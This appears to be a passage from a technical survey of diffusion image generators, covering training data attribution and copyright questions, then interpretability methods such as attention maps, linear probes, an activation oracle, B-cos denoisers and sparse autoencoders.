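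Dai and Gifford (2024) used digits with only black and white pixels, so that two generated pictures could be exactly identical. They divided the training digits into 190 random groups of about 316 and tested the effect of removing each group. Each of their 20 denoisers trained on about a tenth of the data, so removing a group switched off only two of them. Of 3,731 generated pictures, 14 (0.4%) stayed identical in every pixel whichever group was removed. This proves that a picture can be completely independent of every group, but it doesn't show that such independence is common.

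### When the most similar image is the wrong answer

People often attribute a generated picture to the training image it most resembles. Dai and Gifford tested this by removing the unit that contained that training image and generating the picture again. If the new picture still most resembles the removed image, the resemblance can't have depended on training the generator on that image.

Sometimes a match also changes for unrelated reasons, so they corrected for this by removing a random unit as well. If $p_1$ is the probability that the match survives removal of the matched unit, and $p_2$ the probability that it survives a random removal, the false attribution rate is

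$$\mathrm{FAR}\approx\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

For example, if a match survives 60% of the removals of its own unit and 80% of random removals, the estimated rate is 75%. The formula assumes that unrelated disturbances are about equally likely whether or not the match was correct.

The rate generally rose with the size of the training set. In two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and one on clothes, it rose almost without interruption. An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture closest to *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. The picture changed considerably when Dai and Gifford removed Campin's works from the training set. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture closest to Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*, but removing everything by Jones left it largely unchanged.

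Resemblance was already a weak guide in small training sets. The 2024 experiments used 384 training images and tested 1,024 pictures. For each picture, the researchers compared the eight most similar training images with the eight whose removal mattered most when they retrained the network. The two groups shared at least one image for 283 pictures, compared with about 159 expected by chance.

### If no removal matters, is nothing responsible?

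In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai says that if the output stays the same without a piece of data, "then that piece of data didn't affect the output". If that is true of every piece, he adds, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

The argument depends on treating a cause as something without which the result would have been different. Philosophers have long known that this fails when there is more than one sufficient cause, which they call overdetermination. If two stones hit a window together and either would have broken it alone, the window would still have broken without any one of them, but the stones did break it.

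Large training sets contain many groups of images that matter together but not individually. Suppose a generator learned what a particular bridge looks like from 10,000 photographs. If it had been trained without one of them, it would draw the bridge just as well, but if it had been trained without any of them, it could draw the bridge only by luck. By the leave-one-out test, each photograph has no effect, even though together they are responsible for how the generated bridge looks.

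Another way to assign credit is to add the photographs to the training set in random order and credit the one that first makes the bridge recognisable. If this takes 50 photographs, each of the 10,000 is equally likely to be the fiftieth, so on average each gets 1/10,000 of the credit. This average share is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that some researchers use for valuing data. It gives each photograph a small share instead of none, and the shares add up to the whole effect. However, calculating it exactly requires training on a vast number of subsets.

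The experiments support this reading. Serrà and colleagues found that removing 40% of the training images at random had little effect, but removing images selected with MUCS changed the generated pictures. Dai and Gifford's 2024 experiments included ensembles in which each unit was a whole class of digits or clothes. Removing a class generally made the generator produce it less often, and retraining without the class had a similar effect.

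Most of the near copies that earlier researchers extracted from Stable Diffusion came from images with at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. If each file counts as a unit, removing one duplicate would probably change nothing, so an almost exact copy of a photograph could have a very small counterfactual radius. Dai and Gifford suggest that a company could produce "guaranteed" unattributable pictures by generating until one has a small enough radius. This guarantee would fail for a photograph that a hundred websites had posted under different names, unless the company had first grouped those copies as one work.

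The false attribution rate has the same limitation. If the generator still produces a match after the matched painting is removed from its training data, the painting wasn't necessary for the match, but it may still have been one of many from which the generator learned the same thing.

Dai and Gifford restrict their finding to single units of training data and say that it doesn't rule out attribution to larger sets. Their 2024 account lists as a limitation that they didn't remove units in combination. They also note that researchers usually test attribution methods by removing large amounts of data, which explains how those methods can succeed while leave-one-out attribution fails.

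Dai and Gifford conjecture that the radius shrinks because the features a generator relies on occur throughout the training data, so other images can take the place of any that are missing. If they are right, removing duplicates before training should make pictures easier to attribute, and other kinds of generator should behave in the same way. They have not tested either prediction.

An earlier experiment fits the conjecture well. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on 100,000 photographs each, with none in common, and the networks produced nearly the same face. If replacing the entire training set barely changes the face, removing a single photograph should hardly matter. But both sets contained celebrity faces, and a network trained on photographs of churches would have produced something else.

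### From 160,000 images to a billion

The largest training set in the study had 162,770 images. Commercial generators train on up to about a billion, roughly 6,000 times as many. If the power law holds at that scale, the effect of removing a typical image would be too small to see. Dai and Gifford conclude that attributing an output to a single unit is "practically impossible" for contemporary generators.

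This is probably right for a typical image, since a network of limited size can't depend heavily on each of a billion pictures, but it is less convincing for unusual ones. For the bridge, the relevant number is how many photographs of that bridge are in the training set, not the total number of images. A billion-image collection contains many subjects that appear only a few times, and a user can request one of them by name. The study didn't test this, because its text prompts covered only faces from one celebrity collection. Dai and Gifford accept that a generator trained on vast amounts of data can still produce an attributable picture, and cite the near copies from released generators as examples.

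The evidence about artists is thinner than the evidence about images. It comes from two ensembles, one trained on 1,336 faces from artworks and the other on 50,000 works of many kinds. The radius was smaller for the second, but the collections differ in subject matter as well as size. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggests that a generator could still produce an image resembling a Picasso if all of Picasso's work were removed from its training data. That may be true of a large generator whose training data include Picasso's many imitators, but the study didn't test it, and it might not hold for a living illustrator with few imitators.

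### What this means for identifiable pieces

If a generated picture were a collage of pieces that each came from one training image, removing one of those images from the training data should remove its piece. The small radii are strong evidence that typical outputs are not such collages, at least for the generators in the study. They are weaker evidence about small details, because a copied signature in one corner could disappear without much changing a distance measured over the whole picture.

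The result rules out pieces with a unique source, but a picture could still consist entirely of pieces with thousands of interchangeable sources. In Kamb and Ganguli's patch mosaic, each pixel takes its value from the best-matching training patch. If that patch is missing, the next best takes its place, and in a large collection the two will usually be almost the same. Such a mosaic would therefore also become harder to attribute as the training set grew.

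### The dispute over copyright

Wright (2026), in *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI*, reported the finding as proof that no one can causally link an output to a particular work. That claim is stronger than the paper's title, which includes the word "often", and it leaves out the exceptions the paper mentions.

Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". In copyright law, access means that the alleged copier had the opportunity to copy the work, and showing it normally helps a claimant prove infringement. The suggestion seems doubtful, because a developer whose training set included a photograph had access to it, even if the generator would have produced the same picture without it. A small radius is better evidence about whether the output depended on the photograph.

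In MIT's article, Gifford says that the finding raises questions about fair use, whether the outputs are copyrightable, and how authors can get paid. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, draws the more limited conclusion that courts will now need other methods to determine whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence, which reliable attribution would have shown. Those methods would concern the outputs. Developers also copy works when they assemble a training set, and the counterfactual radius can't be used to determine whether that copying is lawful.

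## Reading information out of a running model

Training data attribution searches the training set for the examples that led a generator to produce a picture. Researchers can also record the generator's activations while it runs and test what information they contain. If researchers can predict from the activations where a fox will stand before any fox is visible, they have a clue to how the network arranges a scene. But this is evidence only that the activations contain the information, and further experiments are needed to show that the network uses it.

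### Maps from words to image regions

Cross-attention is the easiest place to start, because it already computes a number for every pair of word and image position. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, turned these numbers into a map for each word. An attention layer has several heads, which are attention computations that run in parallel. If $F_k(x,y)$ is the attention that one head gives to word $k$ at position $(x,y)$, enlarged to the size of the picture, the word's map is

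$$M_k(x,y)=\sum_{\text{heads, layers, steps}}F_k(x,y)$$

To test the maps, Tang and colleagues generated 100 pictures from ordinary captions with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and outlined the objects by hand. They compared each outline with the region where the word's map exceeded 40% of its maximum. The overlap averaged 60.7% of the area the two covered together, compared with 21.1% for marking the whole picture. The overlap was still 58.3% when they swapped nouns between captions at random, so the maps also work for scenes that are unlikely to have been in the generator's training data.

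The map for an adjective extends far beyond the object the adjective describes. When Tang and colleagues kept the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole picture changed, so these wide maps seem to reflect the adjective's real influence.

A large attention weight does not always mean a large influence, because the layer multiplies each weight by the word's value. Suppose a position gives a weight of 0.9 to a word with value 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a word with value 5. The first word contributes 0.09 and the second 0.5, although the attention map shows the first with nine times the weight. Adding up the maps from all heads also mixes useful heads with irrelevant ones. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) reports better maps from selected heads.

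Diffusion transformers make this harder because they revise the text tokens during generation. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) concludes that a prompt's meaning does not simply stay with the tokens that encode it. A map for the token "fox" may therefore miss some of the word's influence.

*ConceptAttention* describes a method for FLUX.1 that doesn't depend on the prompt's tokens. It adds a token for each concept, such as "dragon" or "sky", and processes it with the network's existing parameters. The added tokens take in information from the image without passing any back, so the picture stays the same. The method then maps each concept by comparing the attention layer's output at each image position with its output for the concept. On 4,276 real photographs with some noise added, these maps scored 71.0% on the same measure of overlap,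 compared with 59.9% for FLUX.1's ordinary attention maps.

The maps locate objects better, but they are weaker evidence that a word influenced the picture. A map for "dragon" can be accurate even if the prompt never mentioned a dragon, and the added token cannot have affected the picture. The attention maps of DINO, a network that does not generate images, scored 69.4% on the same photographs.

### Directions that edit a picture

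A different way to find information is to look for a change in the activations that alters one property of the picture. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, did this in the middle layer of the U-Net, where the grid is smallest. If $h$ is that layer's activation, an edit replaces it with

$$h' = h + s\,\Delta h$$

where $\Delta h$ is a direction, such as one that adds a smile, and $s$ sets the strength. Kwon and colleagues call this layer's activations "h-space" and report that it is homogeneous (one direction has the same effect on different pictures), linear (a larger $s$ gives a stronger effect) and consistent across denoising steps. They tested generators of faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms.

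Kwon and colleagues applied their edit only to each denoising step's estimate of the clean image, not to the noise that the step keeps. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) found that editing both also works, though with a weaker effect, and that adding a difference between activations can produce a smile.

These edits show that the later layers respond to the direction, but not that the unedited network relies on it to draw a smile. A search for a direction that adds smiles will return whatever works, even if that change never occurs in normal operation. This is less of a concern for a direction taken from the difference between ordinary activations.

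### Depth in the early steps

*Beyond Surface Statistics*, by Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, is an early study that combined probes with interventions. They asked whether Stable Diffusion 1.4, which learned from flat images without depth measurements, represents how far away things are.

They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each and discarded those that were unsuitable, such as distorted pictures and comic art without depth. This left 617, of which 246 served to train the probes and 371 to test them. Two other networks labelled the finished pictures, one estimating the depth of every pixel and the other outlining the main object. For each self-attention layer and each step, Chen and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the activations. The score for the main object is the Dice coefficient,

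$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where $A$ is the predicted region and $B$ the labelled one. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

| | Main object, step 5 (Dice, higher is better) | Main object, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 (lower is better) | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Image decoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

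Probes on a denoiser with random parameters did no better than 0.30 for the object and 0.95 for depth, even at the last step. The trained denoiser's activations therefore contain information that the probes could not have produced by themselves. The comparison with the image decoder suggests that a network does not pick up depth information just by processing the latent. The denoiser's activations showed the outline of the main object by the second step, when the decoded picture still looked like noise. The network that had supplied the depth labels could not estimate depth from the unfinished pictures until step 11.

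Chen and colleagues then shifted the outline of the main object by about 100 pixels and adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same. In 1,855 attempts, the median Dice score between the shifted outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 between the shifted outline and the original object. A similar change to the depth map, in the first three steps, reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

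This is good evidence that the activations the probes found affect the layout. It is less clear that depth itself mattered, because shifting a whole depth map also shifts the outlines of everything in it. Chen and colleagues addressed this more directly by copying an object's depth map to another part of the scene and gradually increasing its distance. A second object appeared there and looked farther away, sometimes with the blur of a distant background. They prepared these examples by hand, so there is no success rate.

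### Asking questions about an unfinished picture

A probe tests for one property chosen in advance. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model, the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO), to answer open-ended questions about a picture from the generator's activations while the picture is still forming.

The generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer with 24 blocks. Yamamoto and colleagues ran it on 500,000 prompts, with 28 denoising steps each, and recorded the activations at the image positions at steps 6, 13 and 21. A small convolutional network compresses the activations at the 1,024 positions into 64 vectors, which come before the question in the input to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model. The researchers trained the convolutional network and a set of parameters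 added to the language model on about 2.5 million questions and answers. Each of the three steps has its own version of DAO, which took about nine days to train on one processor.

Some questions are about things the prompt specifies, such as what a person is repairing. Others are about details the prompt leaves open, such as the letter's colour when the prompt is "capital letter a". Yamamoto and colleagues discarded many questions that another language model could answer without the prompt or the picture.

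They tested DAO on 1,000 new prompts, with 3,000 questions of each kind. For comparison, they decoded the generator's current estimate of the clean image and showed it to a vision-language model of similar size. They also ran DAO without activations and with activations from the wrong picture. At step 6, the percentages of correct answers were:

| | Details in the prompt | Details the prompt leaves open |
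|---|---|---|
| DAO | 55.3 | 66.6 |
| Vision-language model, unfinished picture | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| DAO, activations from the wrong picture | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| DAO, no activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |

With no activations at all, DAO still answers 37.5% of the second kind of question correctly, evidently by guessing. The activations of the particular picture raise this to 66.6%. The prompt cannot explain the improvement, because DAO also beat a vision-language model that received both the prompt and the unfinished picture.

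The comparison with the vision-language model is somewhat unfair, because that model had no special training on blurry pictures, while DAO was trained on millions of examples of the activations it was reading. A stricter test would train an identical system on the unfinished pictures or on the noisy latents.

Some properties become readable earlier than others. At step 6, DAO already answered questions about layout, the presence of objects, lighting and viewpoint fairly well, and these answers improved little afterwards. Its answers about textures, exact kinds of object, clothing, hair and colour improved much more. Answers about colour and material improved mainly between steps 6 and 13, and those about the number of objects mainly between steps 13 and 21. The early appearance of layout agrees with the depth study, in which Chen and colleagues could move the main object only by changing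 early steps.

### Why readable does not mean used

Suppose a probe predicts depth from a layer's activations with high accuracy. The following argument shows why this leaves open whether the generator uses the information:

1. A probe is accurate if its own operation can recover the property from the activations.
2. Training the probe involves only the activations and the labels. The generator's later layers play no part.
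3. The later layers could ignore the part of the activations that the probe reads, and the probe would be just as accurate.
4. So the probe's accuracy cannot show whether the later layers use that part.

A probe can read information that the generator doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two activations, $u$ and $v$, where $v$ equals the depth and the next layer computes only $3u$. A probe can read the depth perfectly from $v$, but adding 1 to $v$ changes the probe's answer by 1 without changing the generator's output.

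Training can leave information in a network that is useless for its task, because the training objective penalises errors in the output, not surplus information inside the network. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrated this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense was still 82.2% accurate on one such network, compared with 82.4% on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from word vectors that an earlier system had learned, since accuracy fell to about 60% in networks that started from random word vectors.

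Similarly, in the depth study of image generators, the main object's position was about as readable at the last step as at any other, but changing the activations in late steps did little to move the object. By then the object was already in the latent, though the network may still use its position to add detail in the right place.

### Why unreadable does not mean absent

A failed probe is just as hard to interpret:

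1. A probe can find information only in the layer, step and positions it covers, and only in a form that its operation can extract.
2. The generator's later layers can perform operations that the probe cannot, and can draw on positions that the probe does not cover.
3. So the generator may contain and use information that the probe fails to find.

For example, let $u$ and $v$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and let an object be in front when they are equal and behind when they differ. No weighted sum of $u$ and $v$ separates the two cases, so a linear probe fails, but a later layer that multiplies them gets $+1$ for "in front" and $-1$ for "behind".

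DAO's answers about the prompt show how much it matters which positions are read. DAO answered 55.3% of these questions, while a language model given the prompt answered 80–90%. The generator has the prompt available at every step, but DAO reads only the image positions. According to Yamamoto and colleagues, Dahary and colleagues (2026) found that at early steps the text positions also contain a good deal of information about the final image.

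Yamamoto and colleagues accept that low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or that DAO cannot extract it. Properties may therefore become readable in a different order from the one in which the generator determines them. For example, a generator might determine a coat's colour by step 6, but in a form that DAO cannot read until step 13.

A more powerful probe misses less information, but it may compute some of the answer itself. If the program adds no noise after the start, the noisy latent and the prompt together determine the finished picture. A probe powerful enough to imitate the rest of the generation could then predict any property of the picture from the first step, even if the denoiser had computed nothing yet. This concern is more serious for DAO than for a linear probe, because DAO has about 197 million trainable parameters in addition to those of the original language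 model. Running the same kind of probe on a random network, as Chen and colleagues did, helps to separate the information that training made accessible from what the probe computes itself. Probes also find only the properties that someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, the subject of the next section, are meant to remove this restriction.

### Interventions that narrow the gap

Yamamoto and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the information DAO reads affects the picture. In the first, they added a small set of trainable parameters to the generator and adjusted them until DAO gave a desired answer at step 6, such as "Pencil" instead of "Photography" when asked about the medium. The training objective also kept DAO's answers to general questions about the picture the same. If DAO had relied on accidental patterns in the activations, its answers could have changed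 without the picture becoming a pencil drawing.

They did this for eight attributes, including artistic styles, golden-hour lighting and rain, and tested each on 32 prompts. A large enough change to a picture can add almost any attribute, so they compared methods at fixed limits on how different the new picture could look from the original. At the tightest limit, DAO succeeded for 41% of the pictures. Concept Sliders, an established method that learns from pairs of phrases, succeeded for 17%, and the same procedure with the vision-language model in place of DAO succeeded for 16%. At the loosest limit, DAO's lead over Concept Sliders shrank to 81% versus 76%. The steering results show that DAO's answers are connected to something that shapes the picture, but because the procedure changed the generator's parameters, they don't show that the original generator used the same information.

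The second experiment left the parameters alone. Yamamoto and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door. They divided most of the generator into 1,375 components, mainly attention heads and the small networks that follow them, and gave each component $c$ the score

$$S_c=\left(w_c^{\text{red}}-w_c^{\text{blue}}\right)\cdot \bar g_c$$

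Here $w_c$ is the component's output in each run, and $\bar g_c$ is how sensitive DAO's preference for "red" over "blue" is to that output, on average. A high score predicts that swapping the component's output would change DAO's answer.

They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring components with those from the other run, at every denoising step, and had another model judge the finished picture. Swapping four components changed the attribute in 56% of cases, compared with 8% for random components and 33% for components chosen with the vision-language model. With 32 components, DAO's figure rose to 86%. Each figure comes from 80 pairs of pictures, covering five attributes.

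The swaps are stronger evidence that the generator uses the information, because they exchange activations that it produced in normal runs. But a component's output may carry much more than the colour of a door. The small network in the first block scored highly for every attribute, and the altered pictures tended to resemble the other picture overall. To test whether the components matter for a particular attribute, Yamamoto and colleagues trained added parameters in only eight components at a time. This produced the desired attribute in 34% of pictures when they chose the components for that attribute, 17% when they chose them for a different one, and 8% when they chose them at random. The components are therefore partly specific to their attributes. A cleaner demonstration would change only the information about the door's colour and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

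Yamamoto and colleagues list two main limitations. They did not repeat the training with other random seeds, generators or model sizes, so the results may not generalise. They also used language models to judge the results without checking these judgements against human ones, though two different judges agreed on more than 90% of DAO's answers.

### How much of the meaning is in the text encoder?

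Information that a probe finds in the denoiser may have come from the text encoder, which other people trained separately. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) compared the two. The researchers used 1,000 nouns as prompts, each of which people had rated on 229 attributes, such as whether the object is dangerous or has corners. They used linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations of the CLIP text encoder and from those of the denoiser at each of 50 steps.

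The predictions were most accurate at CLIP's final layer. In the denoiser, they were more accurate at the middle layer than at the output, where accuracy fell during the early steps and then levelled off. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP supplies the human-like meaning and that the denoiser acts as a "visual decoder" for it.

The design of the experiment favours this result, because the ratings belong to the nouns and not to the individual pictures. Every picture of a bear has the same rating for danger, whether the bear is asleep or attacking. If $T$ is the noun, $z$ its rating and $R$ the denoiser's activations, which depend only on the noun and on random noise, then

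$$I(R,z)\le I(T,z)$$

The denoiser cannot contain more information about the rating than the noun does. It could have made that information easier for a linear probe to read, but the experiment shows that it didn't. The experiment could not detect anything the denoiser encodes about one bear picture and not another.

This leaves a great deal for the denoiser to learn. The word "bear" does not determine the animal's pose, its distance, the direction of the light or what stands behind it. The denoiser has to supply these details and make them fit together. The depth probes and DAO's answers about unprompted details both concern this kind of information. Kwon and colleagues found editing directions in face generators that had no text encoder, so a denoiser can evidently learn some meaningful distinctions from pictures alone. Braunstein and colleagues propose testing generators without text prompts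 next.

The finding is still a useful warning. If a probe detects in the denoiser the information that bears are dangerous, that information probably came from CLIP. A study of what the denoiser has learned should compare its probes with probes on the text encoder and favour properties that vary between pictures made from the same prompt.

### Denoisers built to be readable

Instead of interpreting a finished network, one can design a network whose calculations are easier to read. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, rebuilt the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from units that compute

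$$f(x)=|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w^{T}x$$

where $w$ is the unit's list of parameters, $\hat w$ is the same list scaled to length 1, and $B$ is a constant greater than 1. The output is large only if the input points in nearly the same direction as $w$. The unit adds no constant, so for any particular input it just multiplies that input by a set of numbers. A whole stack of such units therefore reduces to one table of numbers, $W(x)$, and its output is $W(x)\,x$. If $x$ is the encoded prompt, each word's contribution to each pixel can be read from the table.

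The contributions generally looked sensible. On average, "flamingo" accounted for 27.8% of the total when it occurred in a prompt, and "stock", which usually describes a photograph's licence, for 1.3%. When the generator failed to draw a shark, the word "shark" accounted for only 0.18%. But a large contribution doesn't mean the network has learned the word's correct meaning. Bernold and colleagues suggest that one purple cloud appeared because the network associated purple with flamingos.

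This readability required a very limited generator. It made pictures of only 64×64 pixels and was trained on 100,000 images of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. Bernold and colleagues also removed the part of the text encoder that relates words to one another, to keep each word's contribution separate. The table is still not a complete account of the output, because the noisy image remains an unexplained constant in the calculation. Another version, which predicted noise and used the full text encoder, made better pictures, but a reconstruction from its table looked like noise. In that version, about 45% of the contributions came from the padding tokens that fill the unused length of the prompt.

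## Splitting activations into features

Bohacek and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find concepts missing from finished pictures. Researchers can also train one on a generator's activations. It learns its dictionary of features without labels, so researchers don't have to choose the properties in advance, as they would with a probe. They do have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

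### Why single neurons rarely stand for one thing

A neuron here is one of the numbers in a layer's activation. The simplest way to study one is to collect the pictures that excite it most. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) did this for a layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*. The pictures for neuron 25 all showed animals, but they included dogs, cats and bears. Images optimised to excite that neuron were a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Images optimised for neuron 1214 showed butterfly shapes at one denoising step and only noise at two others.

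The usual explanation is that a network needs to represent more properties than it has neurons, so it represents each property as a direction in activation space, which involves many neurons at once. An activation of $d$ numbers has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem that guarantees at least $e^{d\epsilon^2/8}$ directions of length 1 in which no two have a dot product above $\epsilon$. With 1,280 numbers and $\epsilon=0.3$, that is about 1.8 million directions. They interfere with one another slightly, which does little harm if only a few properties are present at a time. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, though the theorem doesn't show that a given network uses it.

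### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of coefficients $s$, one for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features:

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b)+c)\big),\qquad \hat h=b+\sum_i s_i f_i$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, the constants $b$ and $c$ and the features $f_i$ are all learned. TopK keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Training aims to minimise

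$$\sum_h \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert s\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert s\rVert_0$ is the number of coefficients that are not zero and $\lambda$ sets the price of using another feature. A count changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't reduce it directly. Some researchers replace it with the sum of the coefficients. Others, including Surkov and colleagues, enforce sparsity by fixing $k$.

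For a small example, take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three features: fur (0.6, 0.8), snow (0.8, −0.6) and water (−1, 0). Suppose the layer produces the activation (2.2, −0.4). Fur and snow both contribute to the first neuron, so its value of 2.2 doesn't reveal which is present. If the encoder simply takes the dot product of the activation with each feature, it gets 1 for fur, 2 for snow and −2.2 for water. Keeping the two largest gives

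$$(2.2,\,-0.4)=1\times(0.6,\,0.8)+2\times(0.8,\,-0.6)$$

The method fails when certain features occur together. With fur and water both at strength 1, the activation is (−0.4, 0.8), and the encoder outputs only 0.4 for each. Superposition therefore depends on most features being absent most of the time.

### Which part of the network does what

Surkov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 5,120 features each for SDXL Turbo. They chose four of the 11 blocks where its U-Net takes in the prompt, and recorded what each block added to the activations for 1.5 million captions.

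The researchers used GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to name the features of one block in the shrinking half of the U-Net. They gave it pictures that activated each feature to different degrees, with the inactive regions hidden. It produced captions such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". Its captions for the other three blocks were unsatisfactory, so the researchers inspected those features themselves.

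The features were more consistent than neurons. For each feature in the captioned block, Surkov and colleagues took ten pictures from the 5% that activated it most and used CLIP to measure how similar they were to each other. The average similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.65 for neurons, 0.57 for random pictures and 0.89 for pictures made from the same prompt. They also turned on one feature at a time with an empty prompt. The similarity between the resulting picture and the feature's caption averaged 0.19, close to the 0.21 for pictures that naturally activate the feature and well above the 0.12 for random pictures. GPT-4o wrote the captions without being given the empty-prompt pictures, so this is a fair test of whether the captions predict what the features do.

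A larger test used 296 pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as naming a bunny instead of a pig. The researchers generated both pictures from the same noise, then moved the most distinctive features from one run to the other. In eight of nine kinds of edit, features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than neurons did for the same amount of change to the picture. The exception was deleting objects, which often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

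The edits also suggest that the four blocks have different roles. The last block mattered most for edits to colour, material, background and style, and the block before it mattered most for other edits, such as changing objects. The block in the shrinking half had seemed to control composition when the researchers turned its features on by hand, yet the edits rarely involved it, possibly because the paired pictures came from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so their compositions hardly differed. The middle block's features had subtle effects, and its role remains unclear.

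In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) found a similar specialisation when they ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on real photographs with an empty prompt. On photographs of pets, features in the middle layer grouped animals by position in the frame, those in a later layer grouped them by breed, and those in a still later layer responded to textures such as grass. They named each feature by inspecting the ten or so photographs that activated it most. GPT-4o rated 47% of the sampled features in the breed layer as fine-grained, compared with 25% in the middle layer.

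Kim and colleagues consider GPT-4o's ratings noisy and rely mainly on the standard deviation of the class labels among each feature's top ten photographs. This is an odd measure for breeds, because it treats breed number 3 as closer to number 4 than to number 30. The classifiers they trained on the same activations are better evidence. These identified breeds most accurately from the layer whose features had looked most breed-specific. But, as with probes, their accuracy can't show whether changing a breed feature would change the breed in a generated picture.

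### What can still change at each step

A feature may play a different role at each denoising step. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) therefore trained separate dictionaries for the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To name the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used other networks to outline and label the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if the region where the feature was active and the region inside the object's outline shared more than half of their combined area.

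They used these names to predict where the objects in 5,000 new prompts would appear. When they predicted from the middle block's activations at the first step, the average overlap between predicted and actual regions was about 26%, even though the denoiser's estimate of the clean picture at that step showed no visible sign of the layout. Accuracy had mostly levelled off by the middle step. The 26% would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a program that always guessed the centre of the picture, where objects tend to be.

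They then tried to confine each of ten objects, such as a dog or a book, to a chosen quarter of the picture by adding the object's features there and subtracting them elsewhere. In a separate test on 1,000 prompts, they added a feature for cartoons, paintings or beaches across the whole picture.

| Stage of generation | Object in the chosen quarter | Picture closer to the chosen style or scene |
|---|---|---|
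| Early | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 35% | 93% |
| Final | 23% | 78% |

Guessing would put the object in the right quarter 25% of the time, so the early result is strong. It also agrees with the depth study by Chen and colleagues, in which only early changes moved the main object. The later drop may be partly due to the intervention strength, which the researchers set to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the final stage. Still, the middle-stage changes were strong enough to distort pictures, but they didn't move the objects. In one case, adding the book feature turned a teacup into a book and left the original book where it was.

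The style scores are less informative because any increase in CLIP similarity, however small, counted as a success. Early changes mostly rearranged the picture without giving it the style, and final ones altered only minor textures.

Separate dictionaries also make it hard to follow a feature from one step to another. Tinaz and colleagues chose their style features at the middle step and looked for counterparts at the other two by comparing names, so some early failures may come from a poor match. Surkov and colleagues found that their dictionaries, trained on single-step generation, still worked for four-step generation and for the original SDXL.

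Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, built the denoising step into the dictionary itself. Before encoding an activation from PixArt, a diffusion transformer, their network rescales and shifts it by amounts that depend on the step $t$:

$$h'=h\,(1+a_t)+b_t$$

One dictionary per layer can then serve every step. The squared reconstruction error on new data fell modestly, from 0.0123 to 0.0102. The reconstructions are accurate overall, with a cosine similarity of about 0.96 to the originals, but they may not be very sparse. The largest dictionary had 73,728 features, and if the reported sparsity of 5% is the share that was active, each reconstruction used about 3,700 features, compared with 10 or 20 for Tinaz and colleagues.

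Huang and colleagues identified features by averaging activations over 1,000 images that shared a target element. They report features for object classes, semantic properties and three-dimensional structure. They also use the features for image editing and style transfer, but their main results concern reconstruction, which can be excellent even if no feature has a clear meaning.

### Finding a feature from a written description

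Someone who wants to turn a dress red needs to find the right feature among thousands. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) finds it without captioning the features. For each feature, it collects the 64 image patches that activate the feature most strongly, each from a different picture. SigLIP 2, a network that maps pictures and text into a common space, turns the patches into vectors, and their weighted average represents the feature. A search for "red dress" returns the feature whose average is closest to the vector for those words.

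A search for redness using the vector for "red dress" often finds a feature for dresses instead. Xu and colleagues therefore subtract the vector for "dress" and search with the difference. This increased the average effect of the chosen feature in all 15 dictionaries they tested, on each of three generators.

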